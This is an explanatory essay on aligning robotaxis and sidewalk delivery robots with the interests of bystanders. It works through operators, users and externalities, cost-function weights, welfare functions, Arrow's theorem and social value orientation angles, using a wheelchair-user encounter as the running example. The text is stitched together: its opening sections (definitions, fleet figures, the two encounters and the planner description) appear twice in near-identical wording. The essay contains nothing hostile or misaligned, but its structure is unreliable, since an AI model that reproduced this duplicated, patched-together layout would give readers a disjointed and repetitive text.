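# Aligning Autonomous Agents with Collective Well-Being in Shared Spaces

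## Agents, operators and the people who share a space with them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal with little or no human direction. Some now work in public places. Robotaxis carry paying passengers on ordinary city streets without a human driver, and small wheeled delivery robots carry meals and parcels along sidewalks. A company deploys these machines and sets their goals. Most people who encounter them have no dealings with the company, yet they wait, step aside or run some risk because of the machines. Getting the machines to take account of these people is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems suitable goals. Economists and lawyers worked on versions of this problem long before robots existed, because people with different aims have always had to share roads.

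Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, Reuters). Counts of delivery robots are rougher. The research firm Transforma Insights puts the number of automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide at 28,000 in 2025, though that category may include more than sidewalk robots (*The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, Engadget). Many of the machines are also moving to busier places. In June 2026, Starship Technologies, which had offered robot deliveries on more than 60 college campuses, was sending a fleet of 1,200 robots to cities instead (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*).

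### Two encounters

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a hot meal along a narrow sidewalk, and a woman in a wheelchair is coming the other way. Between them, a tree and a parked scooter leave a gap wide enough for only one of them at a time.

The company that deploys the robot and sets its goals is the *operator*. The customer who ordered the meal is the *user*. A *third party* is anyone whom the robot affects and who neither operates nor uses it: the woman in the wheelchair, most obviously, but also the man walking behind her and the café owner whose tables stand on the pavement. (Real arrangements can be messier. One company may run the robot while another company's app takes the order.)

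The customer wants the meal soon and still warm. Operators tell their investors what they want. Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists a 13% increase in robot speed, a delivery completion rate of 99.9% and lower costs among the highlights of one American operator's quarter. The woman in the wheelchair wants to get past. She cannot step off the curb as a person on foot could, so if the robot keeps coming, she has to reverse to the last driveway. Robots are supposed to stop for pedestrians, but Engadget mentions several reports of people who had to make way for them and raises particular concern about wheelchair users.

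A robotaxi with a passenger on board, for example, might approach a crosswalk that has no traffic light as a pedestrian walks up to the curb. The operator wants many completed rides and no crashes. The passenger, who is the user, wants a quick, smooth ride. The pedestrian wants to cross, and she wants to know, before she steps into the road, that the car will stop. The driver of the car behind, another third party, would like the robotaxi not to brake hard for no visible reason.

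### How the machine picks a path

Software called a *planner* chooses the movements of such a machine. A common design repeats a loop several times a second.

The planner first predicts what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. Inferring people's goals makes this easier. In an example from *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a driver who sees a person walking straight up to a crosswalk can predict her position far more efficiently by inferring that she means to cross than by analyzing the movements of her legs. The planner then generates candidate paths, each with a course and speed for those few seconds, and scores them with a *cost function*, a formula that gives better paths lower scores. The machine follows the lowest-scoring path for a fraction of a second, then the planner repeats the process with fresh sensor data.

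The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis describes the situation as a game. The agent controls its own actions, other players control theirs, and the agent has to anticipate their responses. But Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that prediction alone is not enough, because a model of the world can show what might happen without determining what the agent should do. In the planner described above, the cost function determines that, and people have to write or train it.

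## Agents, operators and the people who share a space with them

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal with little or no human direction. Some now work in public places. Robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver, use city streets. Delivery robots, small wheeled machines that carry meals and parcels, use sidewalks. A company deploys these machines and sets their goals. Most of the people who encounter them have no dealings with that company, yet they wait, step aside or run some risk because of its machines. Getting the machines to take account of these people is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to give AI systems suitable goals. Economists and lawyers worked on versions of this problem long before robots existed, because people with different aims have always had to share roads.

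Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor (relayed by Ramirez for Reuters in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). Counts of delivery robots are rougher. The research firm Transforma Insights puts the number of automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide at 28,000 in 2025, a category that may include more than sidewalk robots (Engadget, *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*). Some of the machines are also moving to busier places. In June 2026, Starship Technologies, which had offered robot deliveries on more than 60 college campuses, was redeploying a fleet of 1,200 robots to cities (King, 2026, *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*).

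### Two encounters

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a hot meal along a narrow sidewalk, and a woman in a wheelchair is coming the other way. Between them, a tree and a parked scooter leave a gap wide enough for only one of them.

The company that deploys the robot and sets its goals is the *operator*. The customer who ordered the meal is the *user*. A *third party* is anyone whom the robot affects and who neither operates nor uses it: the woman in the wheelchair, most obviously, but also the man walking behind her and the café owner whose tables stand on the sidewalk. (Real arrangements can be messier. One company may run the robot while another company's app takes the order.)

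The customer wants the meal soon and still warm. Operators tell their investors what they want. Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) lists a 13% increase in robot speed, a delivery completion rate of 99.9% and lower costs among the highlights of one American operator's quarter. The woman in the wheelchair wants to get past. She cannot step off the curb for a moment, as a person on foot could, so if the robot keeps coming she has to reverse to the last driveway. Robots are supposed to stop for pedestrians, but Engadget mentions several reports of people who had to make way for them, and raises particular concern about wheelchair users.

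Suppose a robotaxi carrying a passenger approaches a crosswalk with no traffic light as a pedestrian walks up to the curb. The operator wants many completed rides and no crashes. The passenger, who is the user, wants a quick, smooth ride. The pedestrian wants to cross and to be sure that the car will stop before she steps out. The driver of the car behind, another third party, wants the robotaxi not to brake hard for no visible reason.

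### How the machine picks a path

Software called a *planner* chooses the movements of such a machine. In a common design, the planner repeats a loop several times a second.

Planning begins with a prediction of what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. Inferring people's goals makes this easier. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the example of a driver who sees a person walking straight up to a crosswalk. It is more efficient for the driver to infer that the person means to cross than to calculate her future position from the movements of her legs. The planner then generates candidate paths, each with its own course and speed, and scores them with a *cost function*, a formula in which lower is better. The machine follows the lowest-scoring path for a fraction of a second, then repeats the process with fresh sensor data.

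The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis compares the situation to a game in which the agent controls its own actions, the other players control theirs, and the agent has to anticipate their replies. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that a model of the world can show what might happen without determining what the agent should do about it. In a planner of this kind, the cost function determines that, and its designers choose what it includes.

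A small example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on this. Suppose the delivery robot's cost function is

$$J = d + 5000\,p$$

where $d$ is the number of seconds the robot loses and $p$ is the probability of a collision. The 5,000 means that the operator would accept 5,000 seconds of delay to avoid one certain collision. At the gap the planner has two candidates. The robot can drive on, in which case the planner predicts that the woman will stop and reverse. Or the robot can itself back up to a driveway and let her through.

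| Path | Robot's delay | Chance of collision | Her delay | Score without her delay | Score with her delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 2 s | 0.1% | 30 s | 7 | 37 |
| Back up | 20 s | 0.02% | 2 s | 21 | 23 |

Driving on has the lower total, 7 against 21, so the robot drives on. The last column adds a term to the formula, $w\,h$, where $h$ is the number of seconds *she* loses and $w$ is the weight of one of her seconds relative to one of the robot's. With $w = 1$, the robot backs up instead. The two paths tie when $7 + 30w = 21 + 2w$, which gives $w = 0.5$, so the robot backs up if her time counts for more than half as much as its own.

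The first version of the formula does give her some protection, because it includes a collision term. The operator wants that term anyway, since collisions bring lawsuits and repairs. When her interests coincide with the operator's, they are included without anyone thinking about her. Her thirty seconds cost the operator nothing, so the formula omits them until somebody adds them.

Adding a term may not be enough, either. If "back up to the driveway" is never among the candidates, the planner can't choose it, whatever the weights are. If the prediction software has learned from recordings with few wheelchairs in them, it may get $h$ badly wrong, for instance by assuming that she can hop off the curb like everybody else. In planners that rely on neural networks, there may be no written $w$ to inspect, because the examples and rewards used in training serve the same purpose less visibly.

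Sifakis separates goals that an agent must respect at every moment, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that it completes and drops, such as reaching a destination. A planner can treat the first kind as hard constraints, which it must not violate to save time. Sifakis also lists the norms of an agent's social environment separately from its mission. A machine can therefore have a complete mission, including a destination and safety limits, without having any norms about who should make room for whom.

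Sometimes the planner finds no acceptable path, and a person helps from a distance. That person may steer the machine (*teleoperation*) or answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, while the planner keeps choosing the movements (*remote assistance*). Coco, a delivery-robot company, used to have remote drivers guide its robots at every step, but according to Engadget, almost all companies now let the robots navigate by themselves and have supervisors step in only when necessary. Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists teleoperators among the things that Waymo's larger fleet will need.

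Remote staff bring human judgment, though they work for the operator, and how much their judgment helps depends largely on when the robot alerts them. If it alerts them only when it is stuck, they never hear about the woman who reverses out of its way, because the robot can then continue.

### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment that help describe what happened at the gap. An AI system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, "irrespective of whether it imposes externalities on other parties". It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society and it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. With $w = 0$, the robot is directly aligned. Raising $w$ moves it only part of the way towards social alignment, because the woman has interests besides her time and there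 are other people on the sidewalk.

The difference between the two is the *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Korinek and Balwit speak of an externality when an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation. The thirty seconds at the gap are one example, and Waymo's empty miles in California may be a larger one. In September 2026, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to the state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo pays for the electricity and tires on those miles, but if the empty cars slow down a bus, its passengers lose time. How much the cars slow anyone down depends on where and when they drive, and taxis with human drivers also travel empty. A robotaxi that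 crashed less often than human drivers would create a good externality for pedestrians who never ride in one.

Social alignment can allow some harmful externalities. Korinek and Balwit ask for the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose. Economists formalize this with a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by what many people gain and lose. For example, deliveries unavoidably delay some strangers, even when they are made by bicycle.

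A perfectly obedient agent can therefore be socially misaligned. The robot that drove on had no engineering fault, since its prediction and arithmetic were right and the meal arrived hot. Korinek and Balwit draw the same contrast with two software examples. In the first, a programmer tries to keep racial bias out of a résumé filter and fails, which is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, a programmer builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, discovers that it is polarizing the users, and leaves it running, which is a failure of social alignment. Better engineering would help with the résumé filter but not with the social network, where it might make matters worse, just as a more capable delivery robot with the same cost function would get through more gaps at other people's expense.

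Direct alignment with an operator produces social alignment only if the operator already wants what it should, as a perfect altruist would. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. For example, an operator might, out of kindness, make its robots stop and flash their lights for every wheelchair, when the people in the wheelchairs would much prefer the robots to get out of the gap.

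### Four parties instead of two

"Operator" and "society" leave out the user, whose interests can differ from those of both. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) distinguish four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer, and society. They wrote about software assistants, but most of their account also applies to wheeled machines if the operator takes the developer's place. This is because the developer in their account sets the system's goals and has its own commercial aims. They consider an agent misaligned if it *disproportionately* favors one party at another's expense. They list six ways this can happen, and add two in which the system harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

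The robot that drives on favors its operator, and to a lesser degree the customer, at society's expense. A robotaxi that edges into the crosswalk to save its passenger ten seconds does the same for its user. A car that waits at every crosswalk for people who are only standing there chatting makes the opposite error, since it delays its passenger for the sake of a collective goal, and quite possibly for no one's benefit. Sidewalk robots also fairly often cause harm that benefits no one. Engadget reports that some stall at broken pavement and that one in Chicago destroyed a bus stop, which can hardly have helped its operator. The two failures in which the *agent* gains, for example by manipulating its user, matter much less here, because a planner that scores paths has no aims apart from the score.

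This account depends heavily on what "disproportionately" means, as Gabriel and colleagues recognise. They point out that an assistant is presumably allowed some partiality towards its own user, so strict impartiality may be the wrong standard. In the example at the gap, the robot backs up both at $w = 1$, which is impartial between her time and the robot's, and at $w = 0.6$, which clearly favours the robot's side. In a case like this one, whether third parties deserve *equal* weight may therefore matter less than whether they get any substantial weight. Other cases will be closer, and for those Gabriel and colleagues would take the standard of proportion from principles that a fair public process produces, not from the developer alone.

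### Several operators in one space

Much of the research on alignment has considered one AI agent and one person whose goals it should pursue. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) argues that this is too narrow because it ignores agents that deal or compete with each other on behalf of different people, as well as harm to third parties. The law has experience with agents who serve several people at once. A trustee, for instance, can have a duty to deal impartially with all the beneficiaries of a trust. But beneficiaries have a recognized claim on their trustee, and a pedestrian at a crosswalk has no such relation to Waymo.

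She also has to deal with companies other than Waymo. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reports that the Texas state register listed 1,302 robotaxis from Tesla and 1,297 from Waymo on 11 November 2026, though registered cars aren't necessarily in service. If one company ran every machine in a city, it could change the whole fleet's behavior by the next day by adjusting one weight in a cost function, but nobody can do that when more than one company runs the machines.

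If two delivery robots from different operators arrive at opposite ends of the gap, each planner predicts that the other robot will back up, as most people do. Both robots therefore drive on and end up nose to nose, with the woman in the wheelchair behind one of them. If one operator ran both robots, it could settle this with a radio message or a standing rule. Small delays also add up, and no operator can see the total. If the woman meets ten robots from four companies on one errand and loses thirty seconds to each, she loses five minutes, but each company's records show at most a few brief encounters.

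Competition can penalize an operator whose robots give way. The operator that sets $w = 1$ loses 20 seconds at the gap where a rival with $w = 0$ loses 2, so its meals arrive later and its costs go up. Every operator might prefer a city in which all robots give way, and each might still gain by being the exception, which would make this a social dilemma. Losing customers to a faster rival is also an externality, but Korinek and Balwit do not count it as social misalignment, because society has decided to allow competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law. Society has made no comparable decision to let companies compete by delaying wheelchair users.

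Korinek and Balwit observe that, until recently, society imposed its norms only on operators and left them to pass these on to their machines. That works if the operator complies and the machine does exactly what the operator intends. Where either condition fails, they want norms that apply directly to the AI systems. One such norm would require any sidewalk robot, whoever runs it, to back up for a wheelchair. It would take away the advantage an operator gains by leaving the wheelchair user out of the formula.

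## Adding up the interests of everyone affected

A norm that requires every sidewalk robot to back up for a wheelchair would settle one kind of encounter in advance. To judge whether the norm is good, or to decide what a robot should do where no norm applies, someone has to compare the losses to the people the robot serves with the losses to everyone else. *Collective well-being* means how well things go for all the people a decision affects, taken together. But people can combine the same gains and losses in different ways and reach different decisions.

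Each way of adding up people's interests is a different social welfare function, which gives every option a single score based on how well off each person would be under it (their *utility*). Korinek and Balwit describe two standard functions. A *utilitarian* function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. A *maximin* function, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, scores each option by the utility of whoever would be worst off under it. A function can also add up utilities but give extra weight to disadvantaged people.

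### One gap, three answers

The gap between the tree and the parked scooter can serve as an example again, with new invented numbers and no risk of a collision. The robot now has three options. It can proceed (A), so that the woman in the wheelchair has to reverse. It can wait at its end until she has come through (B). Or it can back up to a slightly wider spot where they can squeeze past each other (C), which delays them both.

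| Option | Robot's delay | Her delay | Sum | Longest delay | Sum with her delay doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: proceed | 0 s | 30 s | **30** | 30 | 60 |
| B: wait | 45 s | 0 s | 45 | 45 | **45** |
| C: back up to a wider spot | 20 s | 15 s | 35 | **20** | 50 |

Delays are losses, so the lowest number in each column is best. A is best under the plain sum, C under the maximin rule, and B when her seconds are doubled. All three columns start from the same delays, so better sensors would not resolve which option to choose.

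Her time could have a weight other than 2. With a weight of $w$, the weighted totals for A, B and C are $30w$, $45$ and $20 + 15w$. A has the lowest total when $w$ is below 4/3, C when it is between 4/3 and 5/3, and B when it is above 5/3. A designer who thinks her time deserves "a bit more" weight could therefore end up with any of the three.

### A benchmark that nobody can reach

Korinek and Balwit use welfare functions to define a benchmark they call *ideal social alignment*. It assumes that society has complete preferences, meaning that it can rank every pair of options the machine might face, and that society builds, operates and fully controls the machine. Social alignment would then be the same problem as direct alignment, because society would be the operator. In the sidewalk example, the public would own the robot and would have agreed on one column of the table.

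They do not expect this to happen. One obstacle is that a group may have no consistent ranking even when each member has one, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785. For example, three residents might vote on the robot's options. The first dislikes robots that reverse on sidewalks and ranks A first, then B, then C. The second cares about the longest delay and ranks C, A, B. The third gives the woman's time double weight and ranks B, C, A. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another.

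The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in his doctoral thesis that this problem is general. With three or more options, any method of combining people's rankings into one complete and consistent ranking either breaks at least one of a few modest conditions or lets a single person dictate the result.

Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Suppose the robot had a fourth option, D, in which it stopped in the middle of the gap and delayed both parties by 60 seconds. Everyone would rank D below A, B and C, even though they disagree about those three. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system socially aligned if its choices don't contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees. So the robot has to avoid D but may choose any of the others.

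This standard is easy to meet. An operator could give the woman's time no weight, choose A every day, and still meet it. Korinek and Balwit would make it somewhat stricter by accepting near-universal agreement in place of unanimity. They also expect small groups to agree on more than large ones, so a college campus might have a settled view of A where a whole country had none. In some of the remaining cases, society may be happy to let operators decide. In others, the choice will be contentious whatever the operator does, and governance then has to establish a new preference. The gap seems contentious to people who have had to reverse out of one.

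### Whose second is worth more?

Arrow's proof concerns rankings, but a table of delays also shows *how much* each party loses. Adding up the delays can therefore give an answer even when voting produces a cycle. This extra information helps only if a second of delay matters as much to one party as to another.

Two different arguments support doubling the woman's seconds. First, reversing a wheelchair along a cracked sidewalk for thirty seconds may be worse than standing around for thirty seconds, in which case even a strict utilitarian should count it as more than thirty. Second, one might hold that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has more to put up with, even if the loss itself is no larger. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*. Someone who accepts both arguments would multiply the two weights, so a factor of 1.5 for each would give $w = 2.25$ and make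 the robot wait.

The robot's column deserves the same suspicion. A delivery robot doesn't mind waiting, and its 45 seconds matter only because they fall on people: a customer whose meal comes a little later, and an operator that gets slightly fewer deliveries out of the machine. If the customer expects to wait half an hour anyway, she may never notice. A robot-second would then be worth less than a person-second, and $w = 2$ would be an ordinary correction, not a favor to the woman in the wheelchair. (If the robot were carrying urgently needed medicine, the correction could go the other way.)

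No existing instrument measures two people's utility on the same scale. One common substitute is to ask what people would pay to avoid a delay, but rich people will usually pay more for the same relief, so this method gives their interests extra weight. The robot's designers still have to make the comparison, because leaving her delay out of the cost function is the same as setting $w$ to zero.

### Writing the weight as an angle

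Robotics researchers often express this weight as an angle, which they borrowed from psychology. *Social value orientation* (SVO) describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. An agent with the angle $\varphi$ chooses whatever maximizes

$$\text{total utility} = \cos\varphi \times \text{own utility} + \sin\varphi \times \text{others' utility}$$

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) lists the standard reference angles. An agent at 0° is individualistic, or egoistic, and ignores everyone else's rewards. At 45° it is prosocial and counts others' rewards as much as its own. At 90° it is altruistic and ignores its own rewards. At −45° it is competitive and counts others' losses as gains, because the sine is negative.

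For angles from 0° up to but not including 90°, this is the weight $w$ in another form. Dividing the formula by $\cos\varphi$ leaves own utility plus $\tan\varphi$ times others' utility, so $w = \tan\varphi$. Counting each second of delay as one unit of lost utility gives these scores for the sidewalk (highest is best, since utilities are good things):

| Angle | A: proceed | B: wait | C: back up | Choice |
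|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −45 | −20 | A |
| 45° | −21.2 | −31.8 | −24.7 | A |
| 56° | −24.9 | −25.2 | −23.6 | C |
| 70° | −28.2 | −15.4 | −20.9 | B |

The robot proceeds at any angle from 0° to about 53.1° (where the tangent is 4/3), backs up between that angle and about 59.0° (where the tangent is 5/3), and waits at larger angles.

A robot at exactly 45°, which is prosocial by the usual definition, makes the woman reverse. Psychologists also use ranges instead of single angles. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) puts prosocial people between 22.45° and 57.15°, and altruists above that. Most of the prosocial range leads to A, a sliver at the top leads to C, and only an altruist waits. These limits come from a measure of people's concern for others, so it would be rash to read much into how they line up with the options on a sidewalk. But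 they show that the promise "our robots are prosocial" would tell people fairly little, because what a robot does depends on both its angle and the burdens each option imposes.

### Estimating the angles of human drivers

Schwarting and colleagues applied the angle to driving mainly to predict what other people will do. In the research they cite, about 40% of people are individualistic and about 50% are prosocial, so a planner that models every driver as an egoist will often be wrong. For instance, it will wait too long to make a left turn because it never predicts that an oncoming driver will slow down to let it through.

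Their method estimates a driver's angle from the car's movements. They first learned from recordings of human driving what rewards drivers seem to pursue, such as progress and comfort. For a car on the road, the software then computes how a driver with each candidate angle would move if all the drivers nearby were responding to one another as well as they could. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. The software selects the angle whose predicted path is closest to the real one, and the planner uses it to predict what the driver will do next.

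The researchers tested this on 92 merges in recordings from US Highway 101. They scaled the mean squared errors so that a model treating each car on its own had an error of 1.0. A model of interacting egoists had an error of 0.947. Giving the drivers the best single fixed angle reduced the error to 0.821, and estimating the angles as each interaction unfolded reduced it to 0.753. About half of the total improvement therefore came from assuming that drivers have some fixed concern for others, without estimating it for each individual.

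They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers already on the highway. The method estimates the angle that best explains a few seconds of movement, not a driver's lasting character. Most people would be pushy on a ramp that is about to end, and the same person may look prosocial a minute later.

An autonomous car can use better predictions of other drivers to serve its own interests or theirs. Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as predictable driving, which is not the same as considerate driving. In their example of a left turn, the autonomous car waits for an egoistic driver, who won't brake, but turns in front of a prosocial driver, who will. This saves time overall but leaves the braking to considerate drivers.

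### Giving the angle to the car

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) set the angle of the autonomous cars themselves. In their simulated highway, a car on a ramp has to merge into traffic made up of four autonomous cars and simulated human drivers. The cars cannot stop, so a car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp. The autonomous cars learned by trial and error with a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). The reward combined each car's own driving performance, weighted by the cosine of the angle, with the interests of other vehicles and a bonus for a successful merge, both weighted by the sine.

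The researchers tested the trained cars on 2,000 new episodes. When the autonomous cars on the highway were egoistic, a human-driven car on the ramp failed to merge in most episodes. When only one of the autonomous cars was altruistic (at the angle the researchers had found to work best), the merge failed in 74.4% of episodes. When all of them were altruistic, it failed in 12.2%, and the average distance vehicles traveled rose from 268.5 to 334.4 meters. In one episode, a car learned to slow down, move left to open a space, and then change lanes again to get past the traffic now blocking it.

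The drop from 74.4% to 12.2% is weaker evidence than it looks that one considerate operator can achieve little alone, because Toghi and colleagues deliberately built a scenario in which no car could succeed without the others' help. It doesn't show how often real merges require that help. They also report that the merge bonus had about ten times as much influence as the other rewards, so the cars had mainly learned to get the car on the ramp into traffic.

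Toghi and colleagues asked whether this was fair to the vehicles stuck behind the car that slowed down. Both human-driven and autonomous vehicles traveled farther on average than they did among egoistic cars. That is reassuring about the total, but the few drivers immediately behind could still have lost out.

Pedestrians present a different problem because they have no protection in a collision. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated car to drive down a 60-meter road while a single simulated pedestrian tried to cross. They combined two learning algorithms with five social value orientation angles (0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°) to produce ten versions of the car. They then tested each version in two sets of 1,000 episodes. The pedestrian paid attention to the car in the first set and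 ignored it in the second.

None of the cars hit her in either set. The average closest distance between car and pedestrian grew with the angle. In a sample episode, the 0° car sped up to discourage her from crossing, while the 80° car slowed down early so that she could start. (A thousand crossings without a collision is still compatible with a true rate of about three per thousand, which would be appalling on a real street, so this tells us more about driving style than about safety.)

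Two details of the experiment matter more for collective well-being than the main result, because in both the pedestrian's caution got her less room. First, when Crosato and colleagues trained the cars with a cautious pedestrian from the start, every car became aggressive, even at angles near 90°. She kept out of the way, so the cars rarely learned that braking for her would earn a reward. The researchers fixed this by using a reckless pedestrian who always crossed for the first half of the training. Second, the fully trained 0° car stopped for a pedestrian who ignored it but kept going when she was paying attention. The woman who reverses out of the gap could have the same effect on a delivery robot that learns from experience.

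### What became of the idea

Newer work uses the angle in other ways. *SocialTraj* (2025) builds on Schwarting and colleagues by using estimated angles to predict the paths of surrounding cars, assuming that a driver's angle stays steady over a short period. *Learn2Drive* (2025) uses one automated car to regulate the flow of traffic around it, with an angle that can adapt to conditions.

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies the formula to congestion at a bottleneck, where the second term is the *marginal social cost*, the extra delay that one more vehicle causes for everyone. Suppose a narrow bridge lets through one car every two seconds and a driver squeezes in ahead of twenty others. Each of them loses two seconds, so her marginal social cost is 40 seconds. At 45°, she would squeeze in only if it saved her more than that. This formula suits robotaxi fleets better than a two-party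 one, because most of the delay a car causes in traffic falls on people who never interact with it.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a system for generating varied traffic scenarios, rejects the single angle. Its designers argue that one number lumps together a selfish driver, who cares a lot about herself and little about others, and a reckless driver, who cares little about either. The angle fixes only the ratio of the two concerns, so it cannot show that both are weak. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) had already drawn a related distinction between egoism, which concerns a driver's goals, and aggressiveness, which concerns how the driver behaves. Someone racing to the hospital with an injured stranger, for example, may be aggressive without being selfish.

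### Why the best angle tends to lie in the middle

Toghi and colleagues trained many cars at different angles and found that neither extreme did best, and Valiente and colleagues report the same. Part of the explanation is that both extremes make bad trade-offs unless one side's losses count for nothing. At 0°, an agent will impose any loss on others to save itself a second. At 90°, it will accept any loss to save others a second, so a robot would wait an hour to spare someone a slight delay.

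Interaction between agents adds to this. If two delivery robots at 90° meet at the gap, each waits for the other, and neither delivers its meal. If both are at 0°, both drive in. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) includes a rule of thumb that the angles of two vehicles at an intersection should add up to about 90°, with one party assertive and the other accommodating. A total near 180° makes the encounter extremely inefficient, and a total near 0° risks a collision. The researchers wrote this rule into a prompt as an instruction, so it isn't a measured optimum. The rule is also incomplete. Two robots at 45° satisfy it, but if their situations are identical, neither has a reason to go first. They need some difference between them or a convention about who yields.

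The best angle also depends on what the researchers count as good. On the sidewalk, every angle below 53.1° produces the same total delay of 30 seconds, and higher angles increase it, so pure egoism is among the best choices by that measure. If the goal is to keep the longest delay short, the best angles lie between 53.1° and 59.0°. If her seconds count double, the best angles are all those above 59.0°, including pure altruism. Only the second measure excludes both pure egoism and pure altruism.

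Toghi and colleagues judged their cars by the share of episodes with a crash and the share with a failed merge, weighting the two equally so as not to favor either. In their simulator, however, a failed merge is a crash, and the two rates for the group of altruistic cars were almost identical, at 12.8% and 12.2%. Their criterion therefore comes close to counting one thing twice, and it leaves out any delay to the traffic behind. An intermediate angle was best for that criterion in that scenario, so it would be a mistake to copy the number into a delivery robot.

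The formula can also put high angles at a disadvantage. Crosato and colleagues put the penalty for hitting the pedestrian into the *car's own* utility, along with its reward for finishing the trip. At 80°, the cosine shrinks that penalty from 100 points to about 17. At 90°, which they did not train, the penalty would disappear, and a perfectly altruistic car would have no direct penalty for hitting the pedestrian. Keeping the penalty outside the weighted sum would easily fix this. Valiente and colleagues did something similar by adding a safety layer that removes high-risk actions before the car chooses among the rest.

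### Who defines "utility"?

The angle sets how much weight others get, but someone first has to decide what "others' utility" measures. Crosato and colleagues rewarded the car in proportion to the pedestrian's speed toward her goal, provided that she was crossing in front of the car, and reduced the reward when the car was very close to her. This is a reasonable first attempt, but it means that a pedestrian who hurries across nervously earns the car more reward at each moment than one who strolls. Over a whole crossing, slow and fast pedestrians produce roughly the same total because they cover the same distance, but the car loses more time waiting for the slow one. The formula therefore gives the car less reason to yield to an elderly man than to a jogger, which probably nobody involved wanted.

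In *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving*, Wang (2024) describes a car that weighs its own payoff against that of the driver behind it. The car's payoff falls as it accelerates or brakes harder, because it uses more energy. Wang acknowledges that the driver's payoff has no unique definition and depends on the designer's objective. A designer could therefore truthfully claim an angle of 45° while defining the driver's payoff in a way that suits the operator very well.

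Designers can also choose whether the number of people affected matters. SocialTraj plots an agent's own reward against the aggregate reward of the surrounding agents, whereas the study of simulated behavioural experiments uses the average of everyone else's. The two are the same when there is only one other person. If a man is behind the woman in the wheelchair and loses as much time as she does, then at 45° the sum gives a total delay of 60 seconds for A, 45 for B and 50 for C, so the robot waits. The average gives 30, 45 and 35, as it did with the woman alone, so the robot proceeds. Averaging gives each person less weight as the number of people grows, which is a strange property for a robot on a crowded sidewalk.

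One reply is that designers make these choices whether or not they write them down, and a formula at least gives critics something to examine. That is true, but it is an argument for publishing the definitions of utility together with the angle, since neither is much use without the other. Any definition is also limited in what it can capture. SocialDriveGen restricts altruism to things a driver can infer, such as another driver's safety and comfort, because a driver generally can't observe another's goals. A robot can't tell that the woman is late for a medical appointment, but it could still take into account that reversing a wheelchair is hard work for nearly everyone who has to do it.

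### Seconds against injuries

Delays can be added together because they are all measured in time. Including injuries in the sum requires someone to decide how many seconds of delay equal a broken leg, and many people find that question repellent. The usual defense is that operating any vehicle already involves this tradeoff. A robot that accepted no risk would never leave the warehouse, and one that does leave accepts some risk to save time, at a rate that one could work out from its behavior.

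This defense shows that a trade is unavoidable, but not that the same rate is right for every person and purpose. Most people would accept a tiny extra risk on the way to an urgent operation but resent the same risk if it were taken to deliver a stranger's lunch hot. A cost function that uses a single number treats both cases the same, and the people who bear the risk usually have no say in it. Designers can respond by scoring the risk to each person separately, as some experimental planners do, or by ruling out risks above a fixed limit before adding up anything else.

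### When the same people always lose

The option with the best sum can still place the whole burden on one group. If the ten robots that the woman meets in a day all minimize the sum, they all proceed, and she alone loses five minutes. The sum doesn't account for the same person being delayed each time.

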